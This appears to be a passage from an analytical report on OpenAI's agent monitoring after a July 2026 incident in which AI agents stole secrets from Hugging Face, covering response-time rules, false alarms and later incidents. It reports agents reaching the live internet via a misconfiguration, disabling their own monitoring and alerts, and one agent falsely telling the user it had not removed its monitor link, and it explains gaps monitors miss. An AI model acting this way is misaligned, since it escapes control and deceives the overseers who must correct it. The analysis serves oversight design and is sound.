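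Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the backtest. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts and raw reasoning, but they and OpenAI had agreed that the review would not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or the planned fixes. The period under review also ended on July 13, six days before the alert that started OpenAI's response. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it was published. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but doesn't say that the backtest was one of them.

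The backtest still supports the limited conclusion that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning could have found evidence of the attack early, so the missing coverage mattered. But the monitor would have had to read that reasoning while the agents were running. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended together around the start of July 12, about 19 hours after the first leak from Hugging Face. A monitor that waited for the end of each session, like the one OpenAI described in March, would have read those transcripts too late.

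An early alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and a replay can't test whether anyone will. Staff had a correct alert on June 27 and two weeks to prevent the breach.

### Thirty minutes to respond

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alarm is false. The company is also working on stopping evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

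The important change is what happens when staff are unsure. In June, the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless they could show that the alert was false, which they couldn't have done because it was true. This assumes the alert would have counted as one of the most serious, and OpenAI is still developing the criteria for that category.

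On July 19, the two limits together would have required a pause by 13:03, an hour after the alert. A pause by then would probably have prevented the theft of the secrets, which happened at 14:43 according to the timeline.

Both limits start only after the monitor has found something, so neither covers detection delay. Fast agents can also do a lot in an hour. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour. On July 11, agents posted credentials from Hugging Face on their message board 26 minutes after the first leak of secrets. A response within an hour works against an attack that takes days to prepare, if the alarm comes early in the preparation. If the first alarm comes when the secrets leak, the system has to block the action automatically.

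The new rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, because any that staff can't dismiss within half an hour now interrupt a training run or an evaluation. OpenAI therefore has more reason to measure how often this happens, and publishing the figure would let outsiders judge whether staff can keep to the rule. If pauses are frequent and mostly needless, staff may come under pressure to dismiss alerts too quickly.

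### Later incidents and what their dates mean

In September 2026, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. This is better evidence than the backtest because the attack happened after the monitor was built. But it is one case, reported by the company that runs the monitor, and the type of attack was already familiar, since unauthorised internet access was central to the July incident. The case may also make the monitor look better than it is, because an escape it missed would go unreported until somebody found it another way.

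OpenAI agents disabled parts of their own monitoring in two October incidents, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). On October 3, an agent working on a repair misapplied an earlier instruction not to send messages and turned off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other incident, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its connection to the monitor, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. OpenAI discovered this on October 6. OpenAI says that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

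After such a change, the monitor raises no alarms, which looks the same as a period without attacks. Operators can tell the two apart by sending a harmless test signal through the whole system at regular intervals. If a signal is due every hour and one doesn't arrive, staff learn within about an hour that something is wrong. The signal must come from a system the agents can't edit. It must also pass through the same connections as a real alert, because in the October 3 case the agent suppressed the alerts that would have reached the security team.

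The published dates don't show how long either October case went undetected. OpenAI disclosed both in a report that it updated on October 20. ABC's account gives the date of the first case, 17 days before that update, but not when anyone noticed it. For the second, it gives only the date OpenAI discovered it, 14 days before the update.

The same confusion can distort the July figures. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, about eight days after the first leak from Hugging Face, but the company disclosed its role on July 21, ten days after the leak (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face had cut off the agents by the third day but published its disclosure five days after the leak. Disclosure dates are the easiest to find, and they depend on legal advice and the length of the investigation as well as on the monitor. Ranking companies' monitors by those dates could penalise a company for investigating thoroughly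 before it published.
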